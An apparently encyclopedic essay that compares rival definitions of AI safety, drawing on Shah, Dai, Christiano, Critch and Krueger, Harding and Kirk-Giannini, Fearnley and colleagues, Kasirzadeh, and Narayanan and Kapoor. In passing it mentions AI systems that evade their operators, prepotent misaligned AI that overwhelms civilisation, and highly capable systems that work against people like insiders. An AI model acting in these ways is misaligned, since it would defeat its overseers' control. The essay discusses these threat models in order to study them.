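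Their other reason was that some tests take time, however skilled the tester. In the nineteenth century, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. It passed peer review, and it took years for someone to find the mistake. A government choosing a mediator for a nuclear crisis would similarly have reason to want one with a long record in smaller disputes. A better model could help write the mediator's software in an afternoon, but it could not produce a ten-year record of settlements that both sides had kept.

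## Rival definitions of AI safety and the reasons for them

Building an AI mediator for peace talks counts as AI safety research under some definitions of the field but not others. Some definitions limit the kind of failure that counts, while others limit the size of the disaster or the aims or methods of the research, so a definition can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. Public argument has mostly been about which harms count, and much less about how AI has to be connected with them.

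### Technical accidents only

Readers of Shah's newsletter began debating the phrase "AI risk" in 2020, after Shah wrote that AI risk might be solved without extra work by longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. Dai objected that Shah must have meant only some forms of AI risk. One side of the debate wanted the phrase to mean only technical accidents, which would make AI safety the research that prevents them.

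Shah answered that when he said "AI risk", he expected most listeners to think of accidents in which a system pursues goals that are not our own. The research group AI Impacts had looked for people sceptical of AI risk, and all four people Shah had written about seemed to understand the phrase that way. He was generally doubtful about choosing a definition and getting everyone else to adopt it, so he tried to use words as other people did.

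Dai thought the four conversations showed less than this. AI Impacts might have signalled that it was mainly interested in accidents, and people who work on accidents might think of those first while accepting that other dangers count too. He was right that four conversations can't settle what a term excludes. But Shah had a practical point, because if readers take the term to mean accidents, a writer who uses it more broadly without saying so will mislead them.

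Another reader argued that the narrow meaning was also the better one, partly for fear that a wider term would encourage journalists to write about the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. Dai replied that the narrow definition would not exclude a *Terminator* scenario, because it is already an accident scenario, though an unrealistic one.

The reader's better argument was that people tend to hold back their opinions on a problem described as "technical" until they have learned something about it, but feel free to argue about philosophy without any preparation. Physicists face such uninformed arguments over the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the reader thought economists emphasise their models and data partly to avoid them. The reader also quoted a quantum computing researcher, a former teacher of Christiano's, who had drawn closer to people working on AI risk partly because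 they had begun to publish papers on fairly approachable problems. The reader guessed that the technical framing had caused the change. Even if it did, researchers can publish approachable papers on accidents without excluding other problems from the field.

They also disagreed about what "AI risk" means in ordinary language. Dai said that using it only for technical accidents was like using "apple" only for red apples. The reader offered "biorisk" as a counterexample, since nobody wants that word to cover biodiversity loss, or to cover ordinary terrorism because terrorists are living things. Dai answered that "bio" here is short for "bioweapon", whereas "AI" is a term in its own right. The reader accepted this, but took not having known it as a sign of how easily such words mislead. The example suggests that specialists can give a term a narrow meaning, but that outsiders won't guess it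 from the word.

The main difficulty with the accident definition is that accidents are hard to separate from other failures. Dai asked whether choosing the right goal for an extremely powerful AI was a technical problem or a philosophical one, and why anyone should have to decide. He also repeated his worry that AI might produce persuasive but wrong moral arguments, which might lead people to order their AI systems to do something terrible. There, the argument comes from a technical fault, the mistake is philosophical, and the order is a misuse. Researchers could spend a long time deciding whether such a case belongs to their field before they work on it.

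Christiano had earlier defended a narrow meaning for a different word, "alignment". He listed mistakes an advanced AI might make on its users' behalf, such as agreeing to a bad compromise with a competitor or giving in to someone who credibly threatens to blow up the world, but he did not count them as alignment failures. He wrote that people will face such problems whether or not they build AI, and that the techniques for solving them are probably unrelated to those for building an AI that won't kill everyone. He expected AI to solve many of these problems, and to prove the computer science conjecture that P ≠ NP, but he didn't think this made any of them alignment problems.

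Christiano's reasoning counts against including a problem in AI safety merely because AI could help solve it. "Alignment" already refers to the narrow technical task, so there is less need to restrict "AI safety" to that task.

### Every existential risk from AI

Dai wanted "AI risk" to mean any existential risk that AI causes. The earliest carefully thought-out use of the phrase he could find was by Luke Muehlhauser, who had defined it as the risk of extinction caused by AI. Writers now tend to speak of existential risk instead, which also includes permanent disasters that leave people alive. Dai thought this extension was reasonable.

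The history partly persuaded the reader who had defended the narrow meaning. That reader probably gave it too much weight, because the first meaning of a phrase is not always the most useful one. A better argument for Dai's definition is that it doesn't depend on how a catastrophe starts. A dictatorship that uses obedient AI to make itself permanent could be as bad as a takeover by disobedient AI, and people who want to protect the distant future have reason to prevent both.

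The reader was still uneasy about including philosophical failures. Academic philosophers who write about AI mostly discuss questions like whether machines could be conscious, and the reader thought an overly philosophical approach had already done the field more harm than good. This is a reason to choose philosophical problems carefully, but it doesn't rule out a philosophical mistake leading to a catastrophe.

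Dai included philosophical failures only if their consequences "flow through AI". Suppose a president adopts a mistaken moral theory. The consequences flow through AI if she orders AI systems to impose the theory on the world, but not if it leads her to start a nuclear war by telephone, even if a better AI adviser would have talked her out of the war. The war is still a design-reducible problem, so Dai's condition excludes some problems that the design-gap argument would include. The condition is also unclear in some cases, such as when an AI persuades the president of the theory but has no part in the war.

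Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise a closely related definition, which they call the Catastrophic Conception. It limits AI safety, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. They find it in several research organisations' descriptions of their work, and to some extent in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of ML safety, which emphasises long-term dangers and rare but extreme ones.

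Critics of limiting AI safety to catastrophic risks object that much of the field's central work has no special connection with catastrophe. Researchers mostly experiment on existing models, and a method for making a model resist hostile inputs may be useful whether the danger is large or small. A language model writes both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from, so a definition that covers only the bomb instructions separates two problems with a common cause.

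Under the Catastrophic Conception, researchers who study existing models must also claim that their findings will carry over to more powerful ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments and differ only in whether they make this claim. They argue that the requirement works as a kind of gatekeeping, because the researchers who make the claim will usually be those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception. Their objection is right if a sentence in the introduction is enough to meet the requirement. But a method that works on existing models may not work on later ones, so a funder who cares about later models should ask for evidence that it will.

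### Existential safety

Critch and Krueger (2020) used a more specific name for their subject in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction from events in which AI plays a significant part. They chose extinction over global catastrophes in general because it is fairly concrete and most people agree that avoiding it is important.

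Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. A prepotent AI is "misaligned" if humans could not survive the change. A prepotent AI need not be more intelligent than people in general. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the animal's immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger thought an AI that copied itself and consumed resources quickly enough could overwhelm civilisation in a similar way.

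On this definition, a prepotent AI that kept everyone alive under a permanent tyranny would not be misaligned, although many people would call the result an existential catastrophe. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that it might make sense to draw the line elsewhere in work less focused on survival. They also doubted that cases between the two lines would matter much, because most huge and unstoppable changes to the Earth would probably eventually make it unlivable for humans. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and radiation levels, and need clean water and complex food, while machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars.

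This makes it plausible that a randomly chosen prepotent AI would be fatal, but developers would not choose one at random. Critch and Krueger accepted that the chance of survival depends on how much effort people put into safety. A ruler who built such a system to stay in power would presumably want it at least to keep him alive, so a definition cannot safely dismiss permanent tyranny as an odd exception.

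Existential safety is also more than the most serious part of AI safety. Critch and Krueger thought that solving an ordinary safety problem, such as how to keep a self-driving car from hitting people, might help with more powerful systems if the solution generalised, but could give developers false confidence if it didn't. They added that problems people usually class as ethics, such as fairness and accountability, could become matters of survival once AI had enough influence, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public. Existential safety researchers might therefore need research on accountability that people who study car accidents don't.

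Critch and Krueger examined 29 research directions. They chose each because it could be used "in some way" to improve existential safety, whether or not it counted as AI safety or ethics. The directions include work on AI that reports its confidence accurately and AI that helps people deliberate. They included directions with possible bad side effects, because excluding them would have left almost nothing, and discussed the side effects of each direction.

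This test is loose, since a great deal of AI research could help humanity survive. It also comes close to including design-reducible problems. Critch and Krueger thought that people were much more likely than nature to cause human extinction in the next century. They estimated the natural risk with Laplace's law of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so the estimate for the coming century is 1/102, or about 1%. They called this calculation naive and treated the result as roughly an upper limit. The human-made dangers they listed include bioterrorism, climate change and nuclear winter as well as AI, and they noted that safe and powerful AI could help avert other catastrophes.

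If the goal is human survival, an AI that stops an engineered pandemic contributes to it as directly as an AI that doesn't kill anyone itself. Critch and Krueger mention this only as one reason to care about safe AI, and their subject remains extinction involving AI. But their term shows that defining a field by an outcome to avoid makes it easy to justify work on problems that AI did not cause, and hard to justify work on problems that would not cause human extinction, even if they are closely connected with AI.

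### The Safety Conception

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition, the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The definition sets no minimum size for the harm, so research on reducing bias or privacy harms from AI belongs to the field just as research on preventing extinction from AI does.

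Researchers who would accept this definition often don't follow it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain this by distinguishing the concept people believe they are using (the "manifest" concept) from the one that guides their judgements (the "operative" concept). A researcher might say that AI safety is about preventing harm from AI and still be surprised to see a paper on biased hiring software at an AI safety workshop.

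Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering to decide which of the two concepts people should keep, since observing how people use the term can't settle that. This method involves working out what a concept is for and then choosing the version that best serves that purpose. They think the concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical research programmes belong together and help reduce the harms that AI systems cause.

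The first purpose is hard to meet because different kinds of AI safety research can have little in common except the aim of preventing harm from AI. Some researchers argue philosophically about whether intelligent agents in general would have reason to seek power, while others write software that detects unusual inputs. A definition limited to catastrophes would leave out much of the work on unusual inputs, and one limited to engineering would leave out the philosophy.

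For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects, and chooses which experts to send to politicians, by how much they would reduce harm from AI. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm, because the other two have to pass over some useful projects.

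This argument is almost bound to favour their definition, because it rests on the premise that the concept's purpose is to reduce the harms that AI causes, and their definition admits exactly the research with this aim. If the purpose were instead, for example, to reduce all harm that depends on how people build AI, similar reasoning would favour a wider definition.

The comparison also assumes that the unrestricted community ranks its projects well. A broad definition makes more projects eligible, but researchers may still choose among them by fashion rather than merit. A narrow field may do its own work well while other fields deal with the rest. For example, if fairness researchers have their own conferences and funders, leaving fairness out of AI safety need not slow their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best answer is that the definition also affects which experts politicians listen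 to.

Some people may worry that a broader field would neglect extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on extinction would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that other work would prevent more, but someone who disagrees could accept their definition and keep funding the same research on extinction.

Defining the field by researchers' aims can also put identical work in different categories. Suppose two teams make a chatbot state its confidence more accurately, one to protect patients and the other to sell more subscriptions. Even if they publish identical methods, only the first team is doing AI safety research under this definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, whose definition this is, raised a similar objection to the Catastrophic Conception, which they said could separate similar experiments because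 of how researchers present them.

The definition excludes some research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about who may legitimately hold power are not naturally questions about reducing harm. Justice for people an AI system has already harmed is a different goal from preventing the harm. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software may also deserve an explanation, even if explaining the decision does nothing to improve the next one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project with several aims to belong to several fields.

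#### Whether it admits design-reducible problems

The answer depends on what counts as a harm *from* an AI system. In the invented example of failed negotiations, AI added no harm overall, but the bluffing it helped with still caused some. A project to make assistants less useful for bluffing would aim to reduce a harm from AI. An assistant that confirms a wrong dose of medicine for a child has also contributed to that child's illness, even if assistants have made wrong doses rarer overall. The Safety Conception therefore includes some research that someone looking only at total added harm would leave out.

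An AI mediator is different, because it would not correct anything that AI does wrong. Without it, many negotiations would fail for the reasons they always have. On the more natural reading, the Safety Conception therefore excludes the mediator. One could include it by saying that a company harms negotiators when it sells them an ordinary assistant but could have built the mediator. But then every manufacturer harms its customers by selling anything less than the best possible product, and "harm" no longer distinguishes one kind of research from another.

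Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss this kind of case directly, but two of their remarks support the same reading. They say that research on how AI could help people flourish, for example through new forms of political representation, falls outside AI safety. They also reject any definition broader than their own, because it would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm from AI, and they find it hard to see what would unify such a broad field.

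The second remark is hasty, because one could define a field as the study of how the design of AI changes the amount of harm in the world. Research on bluffing and research on mediators would then belong together, since both study which assistant would leave negotiators better off. The field might be too large to be useful, but it would still have a common subject.

### Safety engineering and concept creep

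Some researchers want to define AI safety by the older field of safety engineering, which works to make things like aircraft and nuclear power stations safe. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that if AI safety had to share only this field's aim of preventing harm, the engineering definition would be the same as theirs. It is a rival definition only if it also requires engineering methods, and it then excludes philosophical arguments about power-seeking machines and proposals to license the largest AI models, since neither is engineering.

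Another version borrows engineering's meaning of "safe" rather than its methods. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from a common engineering definition, under which a system is safe if it does not cause an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Deciding what risk is acceptable requires a value judgement, and the answer varies by industry and use. Fearnley and Habli chose this definition because international standards already use it, its meaning is fairly clear, and many writers regard AI safety as an extension of safety engineering.

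They argue that "safety" has since undergone concept creep, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. People later applied the word to adults at work and to messages online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because it came to cover new kinds of behaviour. They also applied it to acts that were milder, unintentional or not repeated, which he calls vertical creep.

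According to Fearnley and Habli, the meaning of "safety" has broadened as AI has become more complex and more widely used. It now includes new kinds of harm, such as existential risk and systemic injustice, which covers biased hiring and damage to democracy. It also includes milder psychological effects, such as low mood after using an app designed to keep people scrolling.

One definition of AI safety treats existential risk as a new kind of harm because it covers the loss of people's ability to direct their own future, as well as extinction. A safety engineer would not traditionally have assessed that loss. Extinction alone would fit the existing category of harm to human health, since it would mean everyone's death.

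On this account, the people who worry about extinction and the people who worry about bias have both stretched the engineers' definition, so neither group can accuse only the other of changing it. But this conclusion depends on taking the engineers' definition as the starting point. Fearnley and Habli compare that definition with more recent statements by governments and AI researchers. They illustrate the difference with quotations but don't measure how any one group's use of the word changed over time. Some of the difference may exist because AI researchers used the word in another sense from the start. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that their comparison includes this shift between fields as well as changes over time.

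They see two benefits in the expansion. First, it encourages a more complete assessment of risk, since someone who checks only a model's data and code may miss what happens when tired or vulnerable people use it. Second, as "safety" comes to cover more harms, developers have to state which ones a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use) addresses and for whom. This is a benefit if developers do so, but the vagueness of the word also makes it easier for them to leave those details out.

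The drawbacks of rival definitions include quarrels within the field and the danger that "safety" will come to mean almost nothing. Fearnley and Habli also mention safetywashing, in which people present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. If every wrong answer counts as a safety problem, a company can describe almost any better model as a safer one. Including design-reducible problems carries the same risk, because a more capable model will often reduce some harm.

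A narrow definition also allows this kind of abuse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that if AI safety covers only distant catastrophes, companies can talk about safety while resisting rules on the products they sell now. Fearnley and Habli recommend that researchers and officials say explicitly what they mean by "safety", but reach no overall verdict on whether the expansion is good.

### The York proposal

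An earlier draft by a larger group at the University of York, *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), proposes that AI safety should cover psychological as well as physical harm, but not systemic harm as such.

They leave out systemic harm mainly because safety engineers can't assess it with their current methods. An engineer can test how often a chatbot produces abuse, but not whether it will weaken democracy over twenty years, because that depends on elections, economic conditions and many other things outside its outputs. They also fear that including systemic harm would give the field too much to do. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun".

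Fearnley and colleagues cite social media as a precedent for including psychological harm. Lawmakers designed earlier rules for static websites and changed them as evidence grew that social media could contribute to depression and eating disorders. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as physical or psychological. Fearnley and colleagues add that psychologists can now measure distress better, so engineers could work with psychologists much as they worked with other specialists when they began to assess environmental damage.

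They show how this might work with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering. The unwanted event goes in the middle, which in their example is a chatbot producing abusive text. Its causes go on the left, such as developers failing to monitor the system, and its consequences go on the right, such as a user's distress. Engineers add measures between the causes and the event to make the event less likely, such as testing the chatbot with hostile prompts. They also add measures between the event and its consequences to limit the damage, such as a cap on how much someone can use the chatbot.

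Their definition of psychological harm is deliberately broad, covering any emotional or mental suffering or distress, including temporary frustration. But a system is unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable, so an annoying program isn't necessarily unsafe. Someone still has to make the hard judgment of how much frustration or sadness is acceptable.

The line between psychological and systemic harm is less clear than the proposal requires. One of its own examples is Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients by telephone. A study of its possible use in the National Health Service suggested that if Dora handled the easy cases, clinicians would see only the hard ones and might burn out sooner. Burnout is a psychological harm, but here it would come from a change in how a hospital divides its work, which nobody could discover by testing what Dora says.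 Another example is people whom badly designed systems have falsely accused of being in debt. They suffered distress because an institution treated them unjustly, so an assessment of psychological harm would still have to consider the injustice as a cause.

Other injustices would remain outside this proposal's definition of safety. If biased software rejects a woman for a job, she may never learn why and may feel only ordinary disappointment. She has lost as much as someone who discovers the bias and is upset by it, but under this proposal the second person's case is easier to count as a safety problem. The distinction is useful for deciding what an engineer can test before a product goes on sale, but less useful for deciding what a research field should study, since researchers can develop new methods for harms that engineers can't yet assess.

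Fearnley and colleagues assign systemic harm to "ethical AI", which on their account covers physical, psychological, social, political and economic harm. Safety is then one part of ethics, and a system can be safe without being ethically acceptable. This division works only if someone takes responsibility for the harms that safety leaves out.

None of this gives design-reducible problems a clear place. An engineer asks whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, and an AI mediator that nobody has built poses no risk. But judgements about acceptability often draw on existing good practice, so they can involve some comparison between designs. Once most assistants question unusual doses of medicine, regulators may regard an assistant that doesn't as unacceptable, even if it is no worse than those people used the year before.

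### One broad label or several names

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks different problems should have different names. In an interview for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), he said that preventing AI from killing everyone and making sure banks' AI systems grant loans fairly are different projects, and that people are usually better off thinking about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made a milder version of the point, saying that people who are worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

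Yudkowsky also said that most people who work on bias have been scornful of the risk of extinction, and he guessed that they were broadening any term for efforts to prevent it in order to kill those efforts. A simpler explanation is that people who study bias may want their work to count as safety because governments and companies have started to pay attention to safety.

Precise names are useful, and a broad field can use them for the problems within it. Medicine covers both skin cancer and broken legs, and doctors have separate words for each. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that "AI safety" is a poor name for the problem of extinction. To show that no broader field should exist, he would also need to show that grouping the problems together does harm.

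Albergotti, then technology editor of the news site Semafor, compares AI safety to the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects people from physical harm at work. He says the agency would have too much to do if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argues that the people who keep criminals from making biological weapons probably shouldn't also decide how ethnically diverse an image generator's pictures are.

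The comparison is more convincing for an agency than for a research field. An agency has one budget and one head, while a field can grow by attracting new people who do different things. But Albergotti also argues that political disputes can spread from one problem to another, which applies to both agencies and fields. In the United States, preventing biological weapons has support from both parties, but content moderation does not. He reports a worry that if both are called safety, conservatives will come to associate all of AI safety with what they call "woke AI".

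Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend nearly the opposite of what Albergotti wants. They think that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that researchers on different harms should publish in the same places. Their example of hate speech and bomb-making instructions supports them on the engineering, because the same method may stop a model from producing either. It doesn't address Albergotti's concern about who decides what to forbid. Nearly everyone agrees that bomb-making instructions should be forbidden, but people disagree about where offensive speech begins. A company could have one team build the filters and different people set the rules for each kind of content.

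Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes that anyone has recently broadened the term. She told Albergotti that work on safe algorithms had always included a mixture of issues and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Albergotti says that for most of the previous decade, a small group worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety", while people who studied bias considered their field separate. Both accounts can be true if Nelson is describing the research and Albergotti the use of the phrase, but neither establishes what the phrase should cover now.

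Nelson's reply to the political worry is stronger. The US government's broad approach at the time included young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, and she said these issues all had some support from both parties. A broad definition need not be divisive if most people want to prevent the harms it adds.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, makes the fullest case for breadth among these writers, arguing that treating AI safety as mainly a matter of extinction makes it harder to regulate. With a broader definition, lawmakers can write rules about failures they can observe without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Companies can meet measurable standards instead of making vague promises about preventing doomsday, and experts in software security and engineering can contribute what they already know. A broader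 definition also lets people who disagree about the chance of extinction support the same rules, such as requiring self-driving cars to obey speed limits.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that today's remedies won't work on superintelligent machines by pointing to aviation, where early aircraft inspections developed into strict rules over decades as engineers learned from failures. The comparison has an important limit, because engineers could learn from crashes that people survived to investigate, while a disaster that ended human control would leave nobody able to write the next rule. Kasirzadeh grants that AI presents fundamentally different challenges.

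Her proposal for a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, partly addresses the problem. Investigators could learn both from an AI system that tried and failed to evade its operators and from a medical program that nearly gave a patient the wrong drug. Reports of both could go to the same office, even if different specialists read them.

Another objection is that talk of extinction brings the field money and attention it would otherwise lack. Kasirzadeh replies that such talk becomes harmful when it crowds out other research or damages public trust, and that visible success on present problems could help justify long-term investment. She still considers existential risk a legitimate subject for research.

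Kasirzadeh thinks extinction has come to dominate AI safety, and she uses the engineering tradition to argue for a broader field. Fearnley and colleagues use the same tradition to keep systemic harm out. Both can do this because engineers have long dealt with many kinds of accident but have fewer methods for slow changes in a society. The engineering tradition therefore supports including self-driving cars and insecure software much more clearly than including the decline of democracy.

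These arguments for a broad label all support including more kinds of harm from AI. Kasirzadeh would include insecure software, Nelson would include fraud and surveillance, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include bias and privacy. AI at least contributes to the harm in each case, so someone could accept all of these arguments and still think that an AI mediator for a conflict that AI did nothing to cause belongs to another field.

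## When a problem falls outside AI safety

Medical researchers use AI to look for cancer drugs, and astronomers can use it to search telescope images for asteroids. If AI safety included every problem AI could help with, it would include cancer research and asteroid defence, and a student could no longer tell from the name what the field covers.

Christiano came close to this objection when he said that AI might one day prove P ≠ NP, but that this wouldn't make P ≠ NP an alignment problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini considered a similar worry, that their own narrower definition might be so broad as to be trivial, and answered by listing research on AI that it excludes. People who want the field to include design-reducible problems need a different answer, because they have to show that their definition excludes problems that have little to do with AI.

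Distinguishing between designing AI and using it removes much of the difficulty of deciding what AI safety covers. Searching for drugs or asteroids is a use of AI, and changing how chat assistants behave by default would not prevent an asteroid impact. But the design of assistants can affect how many people die of cancer. Many people ask assistants about their symptoms, and an assistant that urged people with lumps to see a doctor could save lives that a more soothing one would not. It seems right to count research on that assistant as AI safety, but not research on chemotherapy. Whether work belongs in AI safety should therefore be decided for each research project rather than for a whole problem.

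### Four possible limits

Any of three tests could decide whether a project counts as AI safety: whether it addresses a large added harm or a large design gap, whether it requires knowledge of how AI systems work, or whether AI design offers a better chance of success than other means. These tests are this reference's own reconstruction, though each resembles an idea in published work.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend measuring "marginal risk", the concept closest to added harm. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technology, after allowing for existing defences. They and their collaborators found that openly released models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without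 their consent. They wanted to inform decisions about releasing models, not to define a field. Using marginal risk to define a field would understate the total risk that models add, because it compares each model with existing ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, but *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress in AI, points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half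 of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

This dispute has less bearing on whether a problem belongs to AI safety than on how much priority it should get. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, astronomers estimated in early 2025 that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Taking those measurements was part of asteroid defence regardless of the result. Similarly, finding out whether a suspected danger from AI is real is part of AI safety.

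The design-gap limit comes from Dai's view that developers should consider whether their designs make human failings worse than other designs would. It excludes asteroids, but requiring the choice of design to have a large effect won't exclude much else. If hundreds of millions of people use an assistant, a slight change in its advice about exercise or smoking could prevent a lot of illness.

Requiring knowledge of how AI systems work helps separate a problem from its remedies. Making assistants less flattering requires understanding how training rewards agreement, but designing a ventilation system to stop an engineered virus requires no knowledge of AI. Christiano relied on a similar idea when he said that the techniques for avoiding bad bargains were probably unrelated to those for alignment. The requirement excludes some of the psychology and philosophy that Dai wanted people to do, but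 it is looser than requiring engineering methods, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject. A lawyer who drafts licensing rules for the largest models needs to know how developers train and test them, but doesn't need to be an engineer.

Under the remaining limit, a problem belongs to AI safety only if AI design is more likely to succeed against it than other means. This resembles the "least cost avoider" principle in law, mentioned by Narayanan and Kapoor in discussing liability, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Screening and tobacco taxes will probably do more against cancer than chat assistants will. But the limit would exclude too much if it applied to harm that AI itself adds. Research on brakes is car safety even if lower speed limits would save more lives, and research on making a model refuse to help fraudsters is AI safety even if email filters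 would stop more fraud.

A workable rule is that a project belongs to AI safety if it needs knowledge of how AI systems work and addresses either a large harm that AI adds or a large design gap that AI design is at least as likely to reduce as other means are. Someone could try to get around this rule by describing a problem so narrowly that only AI design could address it, but that would also shrink the gap. The size requirement makes sense only for problems that exist without AI. A bug that makes a game-playing program cheat is an AI safety problem even if it matters very little, because AI causes the whole problem.

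### Neglectedness

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments, international organisations and charitable foundations on which alignment work to support. It points out that alignment makes AI more useful as well as less dangerous. For example, developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, both to improve its summaries and to make it refuse harmful requests. Companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness, so a foundation that funds the same work may only be paying for what a company would have done anyway.

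Guest and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on reducing large-scale risks, because competition rewards them for spending the money elsewhere and usefulness is easier to measure than safety. A company may also keep much of the profit from a system while bearing only part of the harm from a catastrophe, though Guest and colleagues did not try to measure how much. They recommend work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness, such as detecting when a system behaves in a novel way or creating small examples of misaligned models to study. As funders take up the best opportunities, the next best ones will reduce risk less relative to how much they increase usefulness.

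This is advice about what to prioritize. Guest and colleagues don't claim that alignment work stops being alignment work when a company would do it anyway. If a problem had to be neglected to count as AI safety, it would stop counting once enough people worked on it, and would count again if they all lost their funding.

Neglectedness can still accidentally affect whether a problem counts as AI safety, if the design gap is measured from the harm that would remain after companies' planned work. A fault that companies are about to fix would then have a gap close to zero. Suppose that a fault would do 100 units of harm if nobody worked on it, that companies' planned work will reduce this to 30, and that the best feasible design would reduce it to 20. The gap used to decide whether the fault counts as AI safety should be 80 (100 minus 20), because somebody has to do the work. A foundation deciding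 what to fund should look at the remaining 10 (30 minus 20).

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where attackers use its outputs. Whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A fraudster can ask one model to summarise a stranger's public profiles and another to write that stranger a persuasive email about a deadline. Neither request is malicious in itself, and a marketer might make both. The fraud lies in how the attacker combines the results, and perhaps in a web page that neither model is shown.

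A model that refused every request of this kind would be useless to honest people who make them, and one that allowed them would help fraudsters. Developers could give the model more information about its users to help it judge their intentions, but attackers could then steal a lot of private data from it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. These defences were developed against human attackers and can be adapted to AI. Attackers can also train their own models, so restricting models could even help them by leaving defenders without good tools for finding flaws in their software.

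They say the same about biology. AI may help terrorists, but they don't think this makes bioterrorism an AI risk, just as they wouldn't call it an internet risk because information about bioweapons is easy to find online. They think that restricting access to dangerous materials will work whether or not the terrorist uses AI, and that relabelling old dangers as AI risks would lead governments to choose the wrong remedies. *AI Could Break Things*, a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, suggests better ventilation, broad-spectrum vaccines and testing wastewater for new viruses, all of which would also help against flu and Covid. For telephone fraud, it suggests technical measures that make it harder to fake a caller's number.

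Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. In the earlier essay, they say that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They first treated sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. They still think that refusing all such images can be worthwhile, because the public loses much less than if models refused to write emails. They also note that a company can learn more about a user's intentions by reviewing hundreds of an account's requests together than from any single request.

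The argument about phishing is convincing for a model that writes one email. It is weaker for an AI agent that a criminal asks to choose victims, write to them and use their stolen passwords, since that agent can infer the purpose of the whole job. The criminal may be able to hide the purpose by dividing the work among several agents, but this takes more skill and effort. Dai remarked in the discussion of *AN #80*, an issue of Shah's newsletter, that even purely intentional risks might have technical solutions.

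AI could also add to the harm from bioterrorism even if the best remedy lies outside AI. Suppose that screening stops nine in ten attempts to buy dangerous materials, and that AI raises the number of attempts from one a year to ten. The screening works as well as before, but one attempt a year now succeeds instead of one every ten years. Whether AI has any such effect is an empirical question that the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not settle. If it does, better screening might still be the best remedy, and people who work on screening should then do most of the work.

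The AI Futures Project accepts that downstream defences may be enough if AI remains fairly weak, but thinks they would fail against a highly capable system working against people. It compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to check that its employees aren't foreign spies, because a firewall won't protect it from a skilled enemy on the inside. On this view, these defences give people more time early on, but people eventually need AI that doesn't want to attack them.

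This reply has more force against misalignment than against ordinary fraud, and it depends on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed professional canvassers. Giving to charity isn't clearly against one's interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but it makes human ability seem a less reliable limit on AI persuasion.

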